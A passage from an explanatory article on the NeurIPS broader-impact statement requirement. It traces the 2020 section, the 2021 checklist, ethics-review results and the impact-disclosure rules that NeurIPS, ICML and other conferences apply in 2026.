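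General methods can also be more harmful than they look. Boyarskaya and colleagues mention sentiment classifiers, programs that judge whether a text is favorable. Researchers first built them for product reviews, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent. Nobody could reasonably have expected the inventors to foresee that use, but the inventors could have said that their method might perform badly on text unlike the reviews they had tested it on.

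Difficulty is a more plausible explanation, but the survey complicates it. If authors had struggled with the task, more of them would probably have spent a day on it or asked for help. Most did neither, and almost half found the task easy. Boyarskaya and colleagues' idea of a "failure of imagination", a phrase they take from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, may explain how the task could be hard and still seem easy to many authors. A person who can't picture who might get hurt will finish quickly and feel confident.

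Poor guidance affected what people wrote. Some authors followed the template's four prompts rigidly, some discussed only benefits, and others considered only the next few months or wrote about reproducibility. Ashurst and colleagues suspect that some confused the statement with the broader impacts section of a grant application, where applicants are used to promoting their work. The average length was also close to the 191 words of the one example NeurIPS supplied, though many people would write a paragraph of that length anyway. More examples would probably have made the statements more relevant, but not necessarily more thorough.

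Weak incentives best explain the lack of effort. Writing a good statement took time away from the paper just before a deadline and earned no stated reward, and a poor statement could not by itself get the paper rejected. Three-quarters of the submitters in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey thought nobody would take the statement into account. Most respondents who had spent less than an hour on it still got their papers accepted.

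Employers may also have discouraged candor. Prunkl and colleagues point out that companies have commercial and legal reasons to play down risks, and 39% of accepted papers had at least one author from industry. Yet papers written entirely by industry researchers had a lower opt-out rate than purely academic ones, 7% against 11%. Only eight industry papers opted out, which is too few to support a firm conclusion, and a cautious employer would be more likely to remove an awkward paragraph than to forbid the whole section.

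## Why did NeurIPS drop the separate section after a year, and what followed?

Some of the requirement's weaknesses came from its design. In February 2021, Prunkl and colleagues compared it with older ways of checking research. Institutional review boards and funders both see a project before it starts, but the boards mainly consider harm to human subjects and funders mostly ask about benefits. The NeurIPS requirement covered a wider range of effects than either, but it applied later, when researchers submitted their papers.

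The wide scope makes consistent judgment difficult. Prunkl and colleagues cite several studies in which review boards, whose job is much narrower, still varied greatly in their decisions.

The late timing is the more serious problem. A team might, for example, train a face-recognition system on photographs of people who never agreed to it. A review board could have stopped the team from collecting the photographs. By the conference deadline, the team already has the photographs, the model and the results, and an impact statement can do little more than express regret. Prunkl and colleagues still saw some value in late reflection, partly because policymakers might hear about a risk sooner.

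Besides trivialized ethics and a false sense of security, they worried about polarization, in which researchers might split along political or institutional lines, or by who had the resources to write a good statement. The quarrel over Domingos's tweets was an early example of a political split. A separate section could also suggest that ethics is something to add at the end. UK Research and Innovation, a British public funder, had dropped the "Pathways to Impact" section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself.

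Prunkl and colleagues thought NeurIPS should keep the requirement only if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, but they did not call for dropping it. They wanted the organizers to state its purpose, explain how reviewers would assess statements, and provide examples and access to ethics experts. To motivate authors, they suggested prizes, citations of good statements, and a bigger role for the statements in peer review, possibly including rejection of papers with unsatisfactory ones. They admitted that guidance is hard to get right, since too much leads to boilerplate and too little leads to poor statements.

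### From a section to a checklist

By then NeurIPS had already held a public discussion of the rule, at a virtual workshop on 12 December. In its description of the workshop, NeurIPS (2020) acknowledged praise and criticism of the rule, including the worry that AI researchers were not the right people to judge the effects of their work. Hecht sat on a panel about ethical oversight in peer review with Iason Gabriel, the conference's ethics adviser. The organizers, Ashurst and colleagues, gave most of the day to panels because they thought social media did not always help people disagree productively.

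The 2021 program chairs drew on the workshop, a survey of 2020 authors and conversations with researchers. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) wrote that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. They called the 2020 statements and ethics review "a huge step forward" and presented the new checklist as an extension of them, combined with the reproducibility checklist NeurIPS had introduced in 2019.

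Every author had to complete the new checklist, which was part of the paper template. The 2021 version included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a short justification. The chairs preferred "yes" but said that "no" was sometimes fine and not a reason to reject a paper. They also promised to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about harm, an instruction that was missing from the 2020 rules.

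Authors no longer needed a separate section and could discuss impacts anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted toward the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give priority to societal impacts when using the extra page, but had no way to enforce this. An author could instead use the page for another experiment and answer "no" when asked whether the paper discussed societal impacts.

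This gave authors the flexibility they had asked for, and it let them discuss a risk next to the method that caused it. But NeurIPS was now using a checklist, and Prunkl and colleagues had warned against making ethics look like a tick-box exercise.

NeurIPS did more to address the lack of guidance. In *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) conceded that no public guidelines had explained what counted as an ethical problem in a submission. They described 2020 as an experiment and cited Prunkl and colleagues among those who had asked for more structure and transparency. The new guidelines set out the criteria for the ethics review, so authors could at least read them before submitting.

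### What authors did when they had a choice

Most authors stopped writing about impact. Liu and colleagues found a discussion of societal impact in 768 (32.9%) of the papers accepted in 2021. In 2020, about 90% of accepted papers had included more than an opt-out.

The size of the drop is uncertain, partly because Liu and colleagues had to search for phrases such as "broader impact" and "societal impact", which would miss discussions that used different words. To check, they read a dozen of the 1,566 papers without any of the phrases and found no discussions of impact. With so small a sample, the search could still have missed discussions in about one in five of those papers. Even then, only a little under half of accepted papers would have discussed impact.

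The cause of the drop is harder to identify because NeurIPS made the discussion optional, removed its reserved space and narrowed the question to negative impacts, all in the same year. Authors who could think only of benefits had to write a statement in 2020 but had no reason to in 2021. The figures suggest that many people wrote about impact in 2020 because they had to, but don't show whether authors thought less about harm in 2021 or just wrote less about it.

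Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 of the remaining statements, which authors had chosen to write. Only 26 (11%) proposed a way to reduce the harm, and five (2.2%) described one that the authors had already put in place. One of the five was a faster algorithm that reduced the environmental impact of training large models, which sounds more like ordinary technical progress than a safeguard. Liu and colleagues give no matching figures for 2020, so these numbers don't show whether the statements had improved.

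Many authors treated the problem as someone else's responsibility. In 14% of the sample they wrote about malicious users, and others left the problem to practitioners, their whole subfield or future work. In one statement, the authors warned that people could use an algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them, and proposed that somebody should ensure it was not used for harmful purposes.

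### The 2021 ethics review

NeurIPS also expanded its ethics review, from 22 invited reviewers in 2020 to 105 in 2021. In 2020, ethics reviewers had seen only papers with strong technical reviews. Now every flagged paper was supposed to get two ethics reviewers, whatever its chances of acceptance, because the organizers wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive". *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds because its authors couldn't have made the necessary changes in time. They conditionally accepted eight others, all of which eventually got in. The year before, the chairs had rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

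Technical reviewers rarely agreed on which papers to flag. That year NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two independent committees each. Reviewers flagged 23 of the original copies and 22 of the duplicates, but they flagged both copies of only three papers. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882), so reviewers agreed more often than they would have by chance. Still, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

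The ethics reviewers disagreed too. Bengio and colleagues report that when two of them read the same paper, both saw no ethical issue in about 35% of cases and they split in about 26%. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers simply because they didn't like them. Others had missed real problems, and the chairs ran keyword searches late in the process to find papers that used withdrawn datasets or generated faces and voices.

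Dropping the separate section made ethics review harder. Ethics reviewers were not supposed to have to read whole papers, but they couldn't judge from the checklist's pointers whether authors had considered the ethical issues. Bengio and colleagues noted that designated sections on negative impact and limitations make the reviewers' job easier.

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews and found that two-thirds recommended adding material, while 6% recommended removing some. At that stage, adding a paragraph is easier than changing the research. The best evidence on this comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes even rejected submissions. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed 446 papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged and that were rejected or withdrawn before appearing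 elsewhere. In 217 cases the authors had done nothing visible about the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76 papers (17%) had new methods or procedures that addressed it, such as getting consent or removing people's identities from the data.

These figures support the objection that review comes too late, but Nishi and colleagues could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Some of the unchanged papers may also have had nothing wrong, if ICLR's reviewers flagged as erratically as those at NeurIPS. But some authors may have made their changes for unrelated reasons. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics check before the full paper and want authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit.

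### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS has kept the checklist. In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors that they don't need a section called "broader impacts" but should still consider negative effects, and that any discussion must fit within the page limit. In the 2026 template, the checklist question about impacts now covers positive ones as well as negative ones, and NeurIPS asks for a justification of one or two sentences for every answer. It rejects papers submitted without a checklist before they reach review, and publishes the final checklist with each accepted paper.

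The advice to authors is also much better than in 2020. It separates harms that occur when a technology works as intended, harms from wrong results, and harms from misuse, which the 2020 prompts left out. It also explains how far ahead authors should look. A paper that improves the quality of generative models might mention deepfakes, but a paper on a generic method for training neural networks need not.

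Authors can still decline to discuss broader impacts in a sentence or two. *Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (2026), a preprint about software that outlines objects in images, answers "No" to the impact question because potential impacts "are indirect and depend on downstream segmentation deployments". Such software has uses in medicine and surveillance. NeurIPS permits this answer, but readers learn little more from it than from a 2020 opt-out.

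The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has meanwhile adopted something very close to the original NeurIPS design. In its 2026 call for papers, ICML requires a separate impact statement outside the page limit and links to a post written for NeurIPS 2020 for tips. It also supplies a ready-made statement that the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors can copy this word for word if the consequences are well established for machine learning in general, which could cover serious harms such as deepfakes and biased decisions. But ICML warns authors that the statement will be visible if somebody later flags the paper.

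| | NeurIPS 2020 | NeurIPS 2021 | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate section | Required | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Space | Outside the page limit | Within nine pages | Within nine pages | Outside the page limit |
| Impacts covered | Positive and negative | Negative | Positive and negative | Ethical aspects and societal consequences |
| Easiest way to decline | State that it does not apply | Answer "no" or "n/a" | Answer "No" or "N/A" and give a reason | Copy the ready-made statement |

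In 2025, ICML also asked authors whose datasets contained copyrighted material to address this in their impact statements. A specific request like that is harder to satisfy with boilerplate.

Researchers in language processing chose a checklist and made the answers public. ACL Rolling Review, which manages peer review for several conferences, announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that accepted papers at EMNLP, a major conference in the field, would include their completed checklists as an appendix. It based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one, and hoped that authors would answer more carefully if their answers were public. Misleading answers can get a paper rejected before review.

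Computer security conferences are stricter. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025) compared the 2026 rules of six such conferences and found that all six can reject a paper for not complying. USENIX requires a titled ethics section with an analysis of benefits and harms and ways to reduce the harms. This is closer to what Hecht and colleagues wanted in 2018 than anything NeurIPS has tried.

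*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much requiring a statement matters. At the 2024 ISMIR conference, which offered authors an optional extra page for ethics, only 37 of 133 papers used it, and 29 of those discussed possible ethical implications. The statements averaged 169 words, the same as at NeurIPS in 2020. At NIME, a conference on musical interfaces that requires a statement, 49 of 50 AI-related papers had one, but many authors just worked through the topics in the instructions, such as funding and consent. Those instructions barely mention consequences for society, so they may be as much to blame for the formulaic statements as the requirement itself.

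Barnett and colleagues want conferences to require a separate page for impact statements, show authors good examples and collect the statements a week before the paper deadline. They criticize NeurIPS for moving impacts into "a long and tedious checklist" that doesn't reach readers. NeurIPS now publishes the checklists, but after the references and any appendices, where few people are likely to look.

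### Citing the critics

In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), Jessica Hullman proposed a different way to improve the statements. Authors would discuss impacts in the related work section, where they compare their paper with earlier research. They would cite what experts had already written about the harms of similar technology and add their own ideas only where they saw a gap.

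She thought this would help with several problems. Critics have less reason than authors to play down a harm, and authors are better at finding papers than at social analysis. Authors also know what to expect if they leave out a relevant citation, but not how reviewers treat impact statements. And since people often write the related work section early, some might notice a problem while they could still act on it. Hullman was less sure of this last point.

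Nanayakkara, who had worked with Hullman on two studies of the statements, read a draft and pointed out that the requirement assumes authors are uniquely placed to see the harms of their own work. Hullman partly agreed, but she found it contradictory to say both that seeing the consequences takes careful thought and that people who have never considered them will describe them well.

One commenter on the post predicted that authors would cite any critical paper they could find just before the deadline, and that others would copy the citation for years, however bad or outdated the paper was. The commenter also expected critics to rush to publish the standard paper to cite on each technology. Empty citations would be worse than empty statements, the commenter argued, because they reward the wrong papers rather than just wasting time. Hullman replied that researchers with low-risk work could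 presumably still decline to discuss impacts, and that she didn't advocate the statements but expected them to stay.

The commenter was probably right about the incentives, since a citation is almost as easy to copy as a sentence. Authors might also focus even more on harms with a large technical literature, such as bias and privacy, and neglect others, such as job loss. But readers can look up a citation and judge it, unlike a claim such as "we foresee no negative consequences". The commenter's more basic complaint was that nobody had shown that impact statements did any good. The commenter suggested an experiment in which NeurIPS would let a random half of its papers leave out the discussion, and somebody would check a year later whether those papers had worse effects on society.
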